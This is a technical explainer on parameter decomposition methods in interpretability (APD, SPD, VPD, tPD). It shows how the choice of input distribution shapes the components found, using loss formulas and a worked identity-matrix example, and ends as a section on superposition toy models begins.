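# How the choice of input data shapes the components found by parameter decomposition

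## What parameter decomposition does and where the input data enter

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. A network's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that sum to the original, so that the network needs only a few of the parts on any one input. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to one mechanism, such as a stored fact or a rule of grammar, which they can study or change without affecting the rest.

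Researchers test whether a network needs a part on a given input by removing the part and running the network on that input. They therefore have to choose the inputs, which could be a large sample of the network's training text, only computer code, or a single sentence. Different choices may produce different parts. It is still unsettled how much the parts differ and whether any choice of inputs is more justified than the others.

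### Weight matrices, rank-one pieces and ablation

A network represents an input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer multiplies the vector by one or more weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Between the multiplications, the network applies simple nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes the number $v^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and outputs that multiple of $u$. If $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(2,1)$, the input $(3,5)$ gives $v^\top x=3$ and the output $(6,3)$, and the 5 doesn't affect the result. In the usual shorthand, the matrix reads from the direction $v$ and writes to the direction $u$. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are infinitely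 many such sums for the same matrix, so a decomposition method needs a further criterion to choose one.

A *subcomponent* is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A *parameter component* is any vector with one entry for each weight in the network, so it can span several matrices. All the components sum to the network's weights. A subcomponent is a small component with zeros for every other matrix, and adding several subcomponents gives a larger one.

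*Ablation* means removing a component from the weights for one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). It can be partial. For example, multiplying a subcomponent by 0.4 removes 60% of it. An ablation can leave the output unchanged either because $v^\top x=0$ on the given input, so the subcomponent was contributing nothing, or because a later step removes its contribution, as when a ReLU turns a negative number into zero.

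A network's computations do not line up with its ready-made parts, such as neurons, layers and attention heads (the units in a language model that move information between positions in the text). Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but a bad description, because it is far too long and each neuron serves several unrelated purposes. Other popular methods decompose the activations, which are the results of the computation, and do not explain how the weights produce them. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one direction in parameter space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses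 the fact, but on all other inputs one can set the weights along it to zero without changing the output.

Parts of this kind would also make a model easier to edit. The LessWrong post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an early experiment in which retraining a single number, the factor that scales one German-related subcomponent, destroys a small language model's ability to predict German text.

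### Four aims

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out four properties that would make a set of components a good candidate for the network's mechanisms:

- The components sum to the network's weights.
- On any particular input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
- Any combination of the components it does not need can go, and the output stays the same.
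- Each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The aim about combinations is the least obvious, and later points rely on it. Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately contrived decomposition to show why it is not enough that all the unneeded components can be removed together. For every input $x$, the decomposition has a component $\theta_x$ that reproduces the network's output on $x$ and is declared necessary on $x$ and unnecessary everywhere else. One leftover component makes the components sum to the network's parameters. Each input then needs exactly one component and the outputs match perfectly, but the decomposition is a lookup table of the dataset that one could build without examining the network's internals. Demanding that unneeded components can be present, absent or partly present in any mixture rules it out, because $\theta_x$ would interfere with the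 output on every other input as soon as it was switched on.

The stricter requirement also means that two components that cancel each other both count as needed if removing either one alone has an effect, even though removing both has none.

If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, the union of the two sets should still account for both. This is also useful in practice, because explanations of single inputs can then be combined into an explanation of many.

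### The method step by step

The most recent method for decomposing a whole network is VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition. It starts by writing each weight matrix $W^l$ (the index $l$ runs over matrices) as

$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l .$$

The number $C$ of subcomponents can exceed the number of rows or columns. This matters because networks appear to represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The matrix $\Delta^l$, called the *remainder component*, is whatever the subcomponents leave over, so the sum is exact by definition. VPD pushes the remainder to be small and always treats it as unnecessary to the network's computation.

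VPD assigns each subcomponent a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position of each text. At $g=0$, ablating the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, should not affect the output, while at $g=1$ even partial ablation should change it. Measuring causal importance directly would require testing every combination of ablations, so VPD trains an auxiliary network, the *causal importance network*, to predict the values from the original model's activations.

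The predictions then determine which ablations the method is allowed to try. Each subcomponent gets a *mask*, the factor that scales it in the ablated forward pass:

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with $g=1$ always has mask 1. With $g=0$, the mask equals $r$ and can take any value that $r$ can. With $g=0.3$ and $r=0.5$, the mask is 0.65. The remainder component always has $g=0$. Multiplying each component by its mask and adding the results gives a new matrix $W'^l=\sum_c m_c^l u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top+m_\Delta^l\Delta^l$, which differs at each position in the text. The model should produce nearly the same output with $W'$ as with $W$, whatever the values of $r$.

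VPD cannot check every value of $r$, so it samples some uniformly at random and finds others by *adversarial masking*. This method uses an optimiser to adjust $r$ step by step to make the output worse, clipping the values to keep them between 0 and 1. Random sampling alone was too weak a test for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, they could afterwards find permitted masks that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

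The subcomponents and the causal importance network train together, by gradient descent on a weighted sum of five losses. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each (a token is a word or word fragment), write $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities lie from the original's. The two reconstruction losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}=\frac1B\sum_b D\big(f(x_b|W),\,f(x_b|W'(r))\big),\quad r\sim\mathcal U(0,1),$$

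$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\max_r\ \frac1B\sum_b D\big(f(x_b|W),\,f(x_b|W'(r))\big).$$

The next two need the total use of a subcomponent over the batch, $s_c^l=\sum_{b,t}(g_{b,t,c}^l)^p$. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the total comes closer and closer to a plain count of the places where $g$ is not zero. Then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s_c^l,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s_c^l\,\log_2(1+s_c^l).$$

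The importance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ pushes towards few subcomponents per input. The frequency loss $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ is meant to make the subcomponents simpler. Requiring them to be rank-one doesn't fully achieve this, because two pieces with unrelated jobs can sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents with two roles, one for positive and one for negative values of $v^\top x$. Because of its logarithm, the frequency loss penalizes one subcomponent that the model uses half the time more heavily than two combined that it uses a quarter of the time each.

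Last comes the penalty on the remainder, with $N$ the number of weights under decomposition:

$$\mathcal L_{\Delta}=\frac1N\sum_l\sum_{i,j}(\Delta^l_{ij})^2 .$$

In their language-model run, Bushnaq and colleagues weighted the two reconstruction losses at 0.5 each, $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ at $2\times10^{-4}$, $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ at $1\times10^{-4}$ and $\mathcal L_\Delta$ at $10^7$, which is so large because the squared errors it multiplies are tiny. They describe the importance coefficient as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay in use at once. They do not claim that any of these losses, including the frequency loss, is the best possible choice.

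VPD is the third in a series of parameter decomposition methods. The first, APD (attribution-based, January 2025), by Braun and colleagues, learned components that were each as large as the whole network and used a gradient score to choose which to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD (stochastic, June 2025), which replaced these with rank-one subcomponents, learned importances and random masks. VPD (April 2026) added the adversarial masks and the frequency loss, and was the first to decompose a full language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced tPD (targeted, July 2026), which decomposes only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest in one large component per matrix.

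### Where the data enter

Of the five losses, only $\mathcal L_\Delta$ contains no input. It compares weights with weights, so one could compute it without running the network. It also doesn't distinguish between the infinitely many sums that give the same matrix. Everything that does distinguish between them depends on the *input distribution*, meaning the inputs used to fit the decomposition and their relative frequencies. Braun and colleagues include this dependence in their aim, asking for as few components as possible to replicate the network's behaviour "on its training distribution". As Vigouroux and Sharkey note, APD, SPD and VPD all use data that is supposed to represent the full range of the model's inputs. But the same formulas can be computed on any data, and the data affect them in five places.

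**The inputs to reconstruct.** The reconstruction losses compare outputs only on the inputs in the fitting data. Suppose that on all of these inputs, the activations $x$ entering a matrix are perpendicular to some direction $w$. Then $w^\top x=0$, so a subcomponent $u(v+w)^\top$ does exactly what $uv^\top$ does on every one of those inputs, under every mask. Replacing $uv^\top$ with $u(v+w)^\top$ adds $uw^\top$ to the sum of the subcomponents, but a spare subcomponent equal to $-uw^\top$ cancels it. The spare subcomponent never acts on the fitting data, so its importance can be zero, and none of the listed losses penalizes the change. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the same problem when the ordinary method is run on narrow data. The components are right within the subspace that the activations span and arbitrary outside it, and ablating them has unpredictable effects on other inputs.

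How often a kind of input appears in the data matters, as well as whether it appears. The losses are averages, so a large error on a rare kind of input adds little to them. A divergence of 10 on one text in ten thousand adds 0.001 to the mean.

When $p$ is small, $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ is roughly the mean number of subcomponents in use, so it depends on the mix of input data. Suppose two decompositions of the same model reconstruct it equally well, but the first uses one subcomponent on code and three on prose, while the second uses two on either. If a share $q$ of the tokens is code and the rest is prose, the means are $3-2q$ and $2$. The method should therefore select the first decomposition when code makes up more than half of the data and the second when it makes up less. Changing the proportions of code and prose can be enough to change the components found, even if the model stays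 the same and the data always include both.

**The frequency penalty** depends on the data by design, because $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ is a function of how often the model uses each subcomponent in the batch. Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs and is important on $n$ tokens. If the jobs fall on different tokens, split evenly, dividing the subcomponent in two lowers the penalty from $n\log_2(1+n)$ to $n\log_2(1+n/2)$ (omitting the common factor $1/BT$) and leaves the importance loss unchanged. If the jobs always occur together, dividing it doubles both losses. The penalty therefore favors separating two mechanisms only where the data separate them, so a researcher who wants separate subcomponents for two English constructions should include texts that contain one without the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the opposite outcome, merging, in which two subcomponents that always act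 together in constant proportion on narrow data can fuse into one.

The argument for the logarithm depends on the data. A subcomponent that the model uses often has more chances to spoil an output, so it must be stored more precisely, and the number of bits this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. The same subcomponent would therefore need a different precision on data where the model used it more or less often.

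The sum inside the logarithm runs over the batch, not the whole dataset, so batch size also affects the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that the logarithm of a count differs from that of a frequency only by a constant, $\log_2(BT)$, which the importance loss can absorb. Changing the batch size therefore acts roughly like changing the importance coefficient.

**The causal importance network.** Causal importance is defined for one input at a time, by whether the subcomponent can be removed on that input. VPD predicts it with a network trained on the same data as everything else, so there is no guarantee that the predictions are accurate on inputs unlike that data. A wrong prediction mislabels a subcomponent's importance, and during fitting it can also affect what the subcomponents learn, because the predicted values $g$ determine which masks are permitted, and the masks determine which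 errors the subcomponents are trained to avoid.

How much room there is for this depends on the predictor's design. SPD used a very small network for each subcomponent, with the single number $v^\top x$ as its only input. VPD uses one large transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that receives the input activations of every decomposed matrix and uses both earlier and later positions in the text. The importance of a subcomponent at one word can therefore depend on what comes later in the passage. This makes some sense, because ablating a subcomponent at an early word can alter predictions further on. It also means that the length and make-up of the passages are part of the choice of data.

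The adversary's masks are shared across inputs because an adversary that could tune them to each input would reject decompositions that most people would accept. In theoretical models where a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, each idle circuit leaks a little noise into the computation. The noise does no harm because it mostly cancels. With 10,000 idle circuits, each adding $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the total is typically around $100\,\varepsilon$. An adversary that tuned its masks to the input could ablate only the circuits adding $-\varepsilon$, leaving about $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ and ruining the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to call all 10,000 circuits necessary just because such an ablation exists.

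To keep the adversary from exploiting leaked noise, the evaluation makes it use the same value of $r$ for a given subcomponent on every input in the batch. The signs of the noise vary from input to input, so a shared mask cannot exploit them everywhere at once. It can still exploit faults that show up on many inputs. Those are the faults that matter in use, because someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, applies one fixed ablation and then runs the edited model on many kinds of text.

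Training works differently, for reasons of cost. There the adversary keeps a separate $r$ for each slot in the batch and each position in the text, and these values persist from one batch to the next while new texts pass through the slots. It makes three small updates per training step. An update of this kind typically moves a value by something like 0.01, so it takes dozens of different texts to push a mask from one extreme to the other, and there is limited scope for tailoring it to any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a heuristic. The persistent values could get stuck somewhere harmless and make a bad decomposition look good, which is why evaluation starts from fresh values on every batch and allows more steps. (tPD shares them across the batch during fitting already.)

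Under either scheme, whether a fault counts as systematic depends on which inputs are grouped together. Sharing a mask across a varied batch limits the adversary a great deal. This limit weakens as the inputs become more alike, and when the data consist of one prompt, a shared mask is the same as a mask tuned to that prompt.

The data enter again after fitting, when subcomponents are grouped into full components. To do this, Bushnaq and colleagues count how often two subcomponents are important at the same token of a dataset. They rarely needed this step, since most subcomponents made sense on their own.

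### Three things "depends on the data" can mean

Someone who fits the same model on two datasets and gets two different results may have found any of three things.

*The components change* when the two decompositions find different vectors $u$ and $v$, and therefore split the weights differently. Examples are the fusing of two subcomponents on narrow data and the arbitrary behaviour in directions that the data never reach.

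*Only the importances change.* The subcomponents are the same, but the value of $g$ for a given subcomponent on a given input depends on which other inputs were used to estimate it. This is different from a subcomponent having importance 1 on one sentence and 0 on another, which the method intends. Causal importance is defined without reference to other inputs, so the value of $g$ on the *same* sentence should not depend on them. In practice it can, because the importance network has to fit its whole dataset at once and trades accuracy on one input against accuracy on another.

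*Only the set counted as alive changes.* A fitted decomposition usually contains many subcomponents that do nothing, so researchers report the number that are *alive*, meaning that their importance on the fitting data exceeds some threshold. For VPD the threshold is a mean importance of $10^{-6}$. A subcomponent that is fully important on one token in two million has a mean of $5\times10^{-7}$ and counts as dead. In texts where it is fully important on one token in a thousand, its mean is $10^{-3}$ and it counts as alive. Its status can change in this way even if its vectors and its importance on each token stay the same.

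A claim that the components themselves have changed needs the most care, because they also change when the data stay the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several causes. Fitting may stop before it has converged, or the vectors may drift together without changing the model's behaviour. A mechanism of rank two or more also has no preferred set of rank-one pieces. For example, the $2\times2$ identity matrix is the sum of two subcomponents in infinitely many ways, and which way a run finds depends on its random starting point. For two VPD runs that differed only in that starting point, they cite average cosine similarities of about 0.5 between matched vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. It is therefore useful to compare the change between datasets with the change between random starting points, and to compare the sum of any subcomponents that always act together.

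Counts of alive subcomponents are limited evidence of how the input data affect the components. A decomposition on narrow data may have far fewer alive subcomponents than one on broad data because the missing ones are intact but inactive, in which case only the alive set has changed. It may also have fewer because several subcomponents have fused, in which case the components themselves have changed. Both can produce the same count, so telling them apart requires matching the subcomponents' vectors across the two decompositions.

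## One small matrix decomposed under different input distributions

For a 2×2 matrix, we can work out by hand which components each choice of inputs leads to, then compare them. The example below is constructed and doesn't appear in the published papers. The network is $y=Wx$, where $W$ is the identity matrix, so it returns its two inputs unchanged.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a model's activations to choose among the many possible decompositions of a weight matrix $W$. The 2×2 identity is an extreme case of this ambiguity. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$ that lie along different lines, exactly one pair of rank-one matrices sums to the identity such that one matrix keeps $a$ and sends $b$ to zero, and the other keeps $b$ and sends $a$ to zero. Every sum of two rank-one matrices that equals the identity has this form, and when $W$ is the identity,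 nothing in it distinguishes one pair of lines from another.

Suppose the reconstruction has to be exact under every permitted mask. If a subcomponent $uv^\top$ has causal importance $g<1$ on an input $x$, its mask can be 1 or $g$, and the two outputs differ by $(1-g)(v^\top x)\,u$. Both outputs have to equal $x$, since no later layer could cancel the difference, so $v^\top x$ must be zero. A subcomponent is therefore unnecessary on $x$ only if it sends $x$ to zero, and then its importance can be 0, so intermediate importances never arise. The quantity to minimize is $L_0$, the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance on an input, which here is the number that do not send the input to zero.

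### Axis inputs and diagonal inputs

Under distribution A, the input is $e_1=(1,0)$ or $e_2=(0,1)$ with equal probability. The output is never zero, so $L_0$ is at least 1.

Suppose some decomposition reaches $L_0=1$ on both inputs. One subcomponent $P$ handles $e_1$ and all the others send $e_1$ to zero. Since everything adds up to the identity, $Pe_1=e_1$. $P$ can't also handle $e_2$ on its own, because it would then keep both vectors and be the identity, which has rank two. So a different subcomponent $Q$ handles $e_2$, which means that $Qe_2=e_2$, $Qe_1=0$ and $Pe_2=0$. The columns of a matrix are its outputs on $e_1$ and $e_2$, so this settles every entry:

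$$P=e_1e_1^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=e_2e_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Allowing extra subcomponents makes no difference, because a third one would have to send both $e_1$ and $e_2$ to zero, which makes it the zero matrix. The remainder component has to be ablatable on both inputs, so it is zero for the same reason.

Distribution B consists of the diagonal inputs $d_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $d_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, again equally often. The same argument with $d_1$ and $d_2$ in place of $e_1$ and $e_2$ gives a different and equally unique answer:

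$$d_1d_1^\top=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_2d_2^\top=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The axis pair still works on B, but with more active components per input. Neither $e_1e_1^\top$ nor $e_2e_2^\top$ sends a diagonal input to zero, so each diagonal input needs both, and $L_0=2$. The diagonal pair likewise has $L_0=2$ on A. Moving from A to B therefore changes the components as well as their importances. Both pairs sum to the same weights and reproduce the network perfectly when nothing is ablated.

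### Mixing the two

Suppose an input comes from A with probability $q$ and from B with probability $1-q$. The axis pair needs one subcomponent on A's inputs and two on B's, for an average of $q+2(1-q)=2-q$. The diagonal pair needs an average of $2q+(1-q)=1+q$. The axis pair therefore uses fewer on average when $q>1/2$, and the diagonal pair uses fewer when $q<1/2$.

There are also pairs that use one line from each distribution, such as

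$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left keeps $e_1$ and sends $d_1$ to zero, and the matrix on the right does the reverse. Such a pair is called *oblique* because its two lines are not at right angles. The pair needs one subcomponent on each of $e_1$ and $d_1$ and two on each of $e_2$ and $d_2$, so it averages 1.5 for every $q$.

| Pair | Mean $L_0$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ |
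|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | $2-q$ | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Diagonal | $1+q$ | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Oblique | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At $q=1/2$ the axis pair, the diagonal pair and all four oblique pairs tie. The frequency loss doesn't break the tie, because every subcomponent in these pairs is needed on exactly three quarters of the inputs. The pair a fitting run finds would then depend on its random starting point. The switch near $q=1/2$ would also be less sharp in practice than in theory. At $q=0.51$, for example, the two averages are 1.49 and 1.51, so an imperfect optimiser could easily end up with the slightly worse pair.

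In general, a pair of subcomponents has an $L_0$ of 1 on inputs along either of its two lines and 2 everywhere else. Its mean $L_0$ is therefore 2 minus the share of the data on those lines, so the best pair uses the two most common lines. Adding more subcomponents can't lower the mean further. If $L_0$ were 1 on three different lines, the subcomponent active on one of them would have to send the other two to zero, which would make it the zero matrix.

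An oblique pair can have the fewest active components on average when some inputs are more likely than others. If the data are 50% $e_1$, 30% $d_1$, 15% $e_2$ and 5% $d_2$, the pair built on $e_1$ and $d_1$ averages 1.2 active components per input, compared with 1.35 for the axis pair and 1.65 for the diagonal pair.

If the inputs point in all directions equally, no single line contains a meaningful share of the data. Both members of every pair are needed on practically every input, so the average number active is 2. It then makes more sense to treat the two as a single rank-two component, the identity itself. In one of the SPD paper's toy networks, for example, 50 subcomponents of the output matrices are active together for every input feature, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one rank-50 identity component.

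### A direction that the data never reach

Distribution C consists of $e_1$ only. For any number $t$, define

$$P_t=e_1(e_1+t\,e_2)^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_t=(e_2-t\,e_1)e_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The terms in $t$ cancel, so $P_t+Q_t$ is the identity. $P_t$ maps $e_1$ to itself and $Q_t$ maps it to zero, so on $e_1$, $P_t$ has importance 1, $Q_t$ has importance 0, and $L_0=1$ for every $t$.

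As in the general case described earlier, none of the five loss terms depends on $t$. The reconstruction is exact under every mask, $P_t$ is always in use and $Q_t$ never is, and the remainder is zero.

Weight decay, a common optimiser setting that steadily shrinks all fitted numbers, would favor small $t$, but Bushnaq and colleagues set it to zero when they fitted VPD. Without weight decay, $t$ depends only on the starting point and path of the optimisation.

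Removing $P_0$ from the network has the same effect as removing $P_5$ on distribution C, but the effects can differ on other inputs. For example, the network still maps $e_2=(0,1)$ to itself without $P_0$, whereas removing $P_5$ leaves $Q_5$, which maps $e_2$ to $(-5,1)$.

Now add $e_2$ to the data and require that $P_t$ be ablatable there. Since $P_te_2=t\,e_1$, this forces $t=0$. The importance loss supplies the requirement, because for any other $t$ both subcomponents are needed on $e_2$. So inputs on which a component is *not* needed help to define it. (Vigouroux and Sharkey fit their targeted decompositions on general text alongside the target data partly for this reason.)

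Including $e_2$ in the data determines $t$ only because the decomposition must work when any combination of unneeded components is removed. If it only had to work when all of them were removed together, one could keep $P_t$ with any $t$, use $e_2e_2^\top$ for $e_2$, and add a spare subcomponent $-t\,e_1e_2^\top$ with importance 0 everywhere. On $e_2$, the spare cancels the unwanted output of $P_t$ when both are present, and neither contributes when both are absent. This decomposition fails only when a mask removes one of the two without the other.

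The value of $t$ also depends on which input is added. If the extra input is $d_1$ instead of $e_2$, then $P_td_1=(1+t)\,e_1/\sqrt2$, and requiring this to vanish gives $t=-1$. This is a reason not to fix $t$ by preferring small weights. That preference gives $t=0$ on distribution C, which is correct if the network's other inputs lie along $e_2$ but not if they lie along $d_1$. Cao and colleagues are right that activations can resolve an ambiguity in the weights, but only for the directions that appear in the data.

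### Measuring whether two components agree

Whether $P_0$ and $P_5$ count as the same component depends on how one compares them. A standard measure is the *Frobenius cosine similarity*, which treats two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(M,N)=\frac{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}N_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}N_{ij}^2}}.$$

For $P_0$ and $P_5$, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1\times\sqrt{26}$, so the similarity is about 0.196, which means they are nearly unrelated by this measure.

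One can instead compare the matrices' outputs on the data. This weighted similarity replaces the sum in the numerator with the average of $(Mx)^\top(Nx)$ over the data, and changes the two factors in the denominator to match. The average equals $\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma N^\top)$, where $\Sigma$ is the second moment of the inputs, the average of $xx^\top$. On distribution C both matrices return $e_1$, so their weighted similarity is exactly 1. For $Q_0$ and $Q_5$ it is zero divided by zero, because both return zero on every input from C.

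The weighted similarity of $P_0$ and $P_5$ falls quickly as $e_2$ enters the data. It is 0.89 with 1% of $e_2$, 0.51 with 10%, and 0.196 with 50%, which is the same as the plain similarity. The plain measure is the weighted measure with $\Sigma$ proportional to the identity, so that all directions carry equal weight. Using it is therefore also a choice of input distribution, although the choice is easy to overlook.

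The second moment of the inputs is a fair basis for comparing components, but it can't predict which components a decomposition will find. Distributions A and B have the same second moment, $\tfrac12 I$, but lead to different decompositions because their inputs lie on different lines. Averaging $xx^\top$ discards that information. By either measure, each axis component has a similarity of 0.5 with each diagonal component.

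In an appendix on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use their own data-weighted similarity to compare attention heads. For each head they use the matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what information the head copies and where it writes it. They weight by the data because a network doesn't use all directions equally, so two heads might overlap mainly in directions with hardly any activity. They multiply $W_{OV}$ by the principal axes of the activations, each scaled by how much the activations vary along it. From the result $\tilde W$ they form $\tilde W^\top\tilde W$ and $\tilde W\tilde W^\top$, which record the directions the head reads from and writes to, and compare each of these between heads using the Frobenius cosine.

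Bushnaq and colleagues first subtract the mean activation, which completely changes the result on narrow data. On distribution C every input equals the mean, so the subtraction leaves zero and the similarity is undefined. On distribution A the mean is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the inputs differ from it by $\pm(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. $P_0$ and $P_5$ both send this vector to a multiple of $e_1$, with opposite signs. The products $\tilde W^\top\tilde W$ and $\tilde W\tilde W^\top$ do not preserve the sign, so the similarity is 1, although the two matrices behave very differently on $e_2$. Subtracting the mean is reasonable for Bushnaq and colleagues because they ask what varying information the heads move. But ablating a component removes its response to the whole activation, including the constant part, so the uncentered version seems better suited to comparing components.

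High weighted similarity also means less when the data are narrow. On C, any two matrices that send $e_1$ to a positive multiple of $e_1$ score 1, regardless of how they act on other directions. Bushnaq and colleagues note a milder form of this problem with heads, where even unrelated matrices can overlap a good deal when the activations occupy few directions. They therefore compute a baseline from random matrices weighted by the same data. Without weighting, the expected score for two random heads of their model's size is about 0.143.

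### When splitting a subcomponent pays

The matrix $W=(1\;\;1)$, which adds the two coordinates, shows what the frequency loss is for. The identity doesn't show this because it has rank two and so needs at least two subcomponents. $W$ has rank one, so it can be a single subcomponent, but it can also be split into two, $(1\;\;0)$ and $(0\;\;1)$.

The losses here are for a batch of 100 positions from distribution A, 50 with each input, and omit the common factor $1/BT$. The single subcomponent is in use at all 100 positions, so its frequency loss is $100\log_2 101\approx666$. If it is split in two, each half is in use at 50 positions, and their combined frequency loss is $2\times50\log_2 51\approx567$. The importance loss is 100 in both cases.

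If instead every input is $(1,1)$, both halves are used at all 100 positions. Splitting then doubles the frequency loss to about 1,332 and the importance loss to 200. Splitting is an even worse choice under distribution B. The two coordinates of $d_2$ cancel, so the single subcomponent is needed only on $d_1$, and its frequency loss is about 284. With the split, both halves are also needed on $d_2$, because removing either one alone makes the output nonzero.

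Splitting the subcomponent lowers the combined loss only if the two halves are seldom in use together. In VPD the frequency loss has half the weight of the importance loss, which gives a combined loss of 433 for the single subcomponent and 384 for two halves that are never in use together. If both halves are in use at 10 of the 100 positions and only one is in use at each of the rest, the combined loss is 429, so splitting still lowers it. With overlap at 12 positions it is 439, which is higher than without splitting. The limit also depends on batch size. With 10,000 positions instead of 100, the tolerable overlap falls from about 10% to about 6%.

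Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the frequency loss with a network from Alex Gibson's 2025 post *Ping pong computation in superposition*. It packs many small circuits into one network on the assumption that exactly one of them runs on any forward pass. Each layer is divided into blocks of neurons, and the input contains the data to process and labels for a source block and a destination block. The data start in the source block. The destination label adds a huge negative number to every other block in the next layer, so the ReLU sets them to zero and only the destination block can respond. In the next step the roles reverse and the data return to the source block, and the data keep alternating between the two blocks in this way. Each combination of source and destination can have its own weights, so there are far more circuits than blocks.

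In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits, in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. Suppose the eight circuits in a group all read from the same neuron $i$, and circuit $j$ writes to neuron $j$ with weight $w_j$. Their sum is

$$\sum_j w_j\,e_je_i^\top=\Big(\sum_j w_je_j\Big)e_i^\top ,$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. As a subcomponent, it is important exactly when one of the eight circuits is running. The importance loss is therefore the same for eight merged subcomponents as for 64 separate ones, even though each merged one does eight unrelated jobs.

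The frequency loss does distinguish the merged subcomponent from the eight separate ones. If a group is in use at 800 positions and each of its circuits at 100, the merged subcomponent has a frequency loss of $800\log_2 801\approx7{,}717$, while the eight separate ones have a total of $800\log_2 101\approx5{,}327$. This difference again requires data that use all eight circuits. If the fitting data contain only one destination for source $i$, the weights to the other seven neurons have no effect on any output, and the merged subcomponent and the single circuit have the same loss. The data then don't determine the direction the subcomponent writes to, just as distribution C didn't determine the direction $P_t$ reads from.

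### What the linear example leaves out

The main thing missing from $y=Wx$ is a nonlinearity that can discard a subcomponent's output. Without one, ablating a subcomponent is harmless only if that subcomponent sends the input to zero. In the ping pong network, all eight circuits in the group read the same active neuron and produce nonzero outputs, but seven are unnecessary because the ReLU discards what they write. With nonlinear layers, whether a component is needed therefore depends on the whole path from the component to the output. Two subcomponents with the same read direction can then be important on different inputs, which is impossible in the linear example.

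The other large simplification is exact reconstruction. Real activations are never exactly $e_1$. If the input is $(1,\,0.01)$, exact reconstruction requires both axis subcomponents, and the axis pair loses its advantage. An actual fit can drop $e_2e_2^\top$ on this input with a squared error of 0.0001, which is usually acceptable in exchange for using one fewer subcomponent. Tolerating small errors therefore makes sparse decompositions possible on noisy data, but it also loosens the constraints from rare inputs. Suppose $e_2$ makes up one input in a thousand. Ablating $P_t$ on those inputs adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error when $t=5$, and 0.00001 when $t=0.1$. So in practice a rare input may rule out a very wrong read direction without determining the right one.

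In a language model, the researcher chooses the texts but not the activations that reach a given matrix. Whether two directions appear separately there depends on how the earlier layers process the texts, so a corpus that looks varied to a reader could still give the matrix a narrow range of inputs.

The example also takes the importances as given. If the causal importance network wrongly assigns $P_t$ an importance of 1 on $e_2$, training never ablates $P_t$ on that input, so including $e_2$ in the data does not constrain $t$ until the importance loss lowers the predicted importance.

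## Toy networks decomposed on synthetic inputs

The identity matrix has no correct decomposition, but small networks trained on artificial tasks come closer to having one. Because researchers design the task, they can often predict which mechanisms the network should contain and check whether a decomposition finds them. They also write the program that generates the inputs. In the experiments on trained toy networks described here, they fitted each decomposition on the same distribution they used to train the network.

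### Features in superposition

In these tasks, a *feature* is one entry of the input vector. A network holds features in *superposition* when it represents more of them than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues introduced a minimal example in 2022:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

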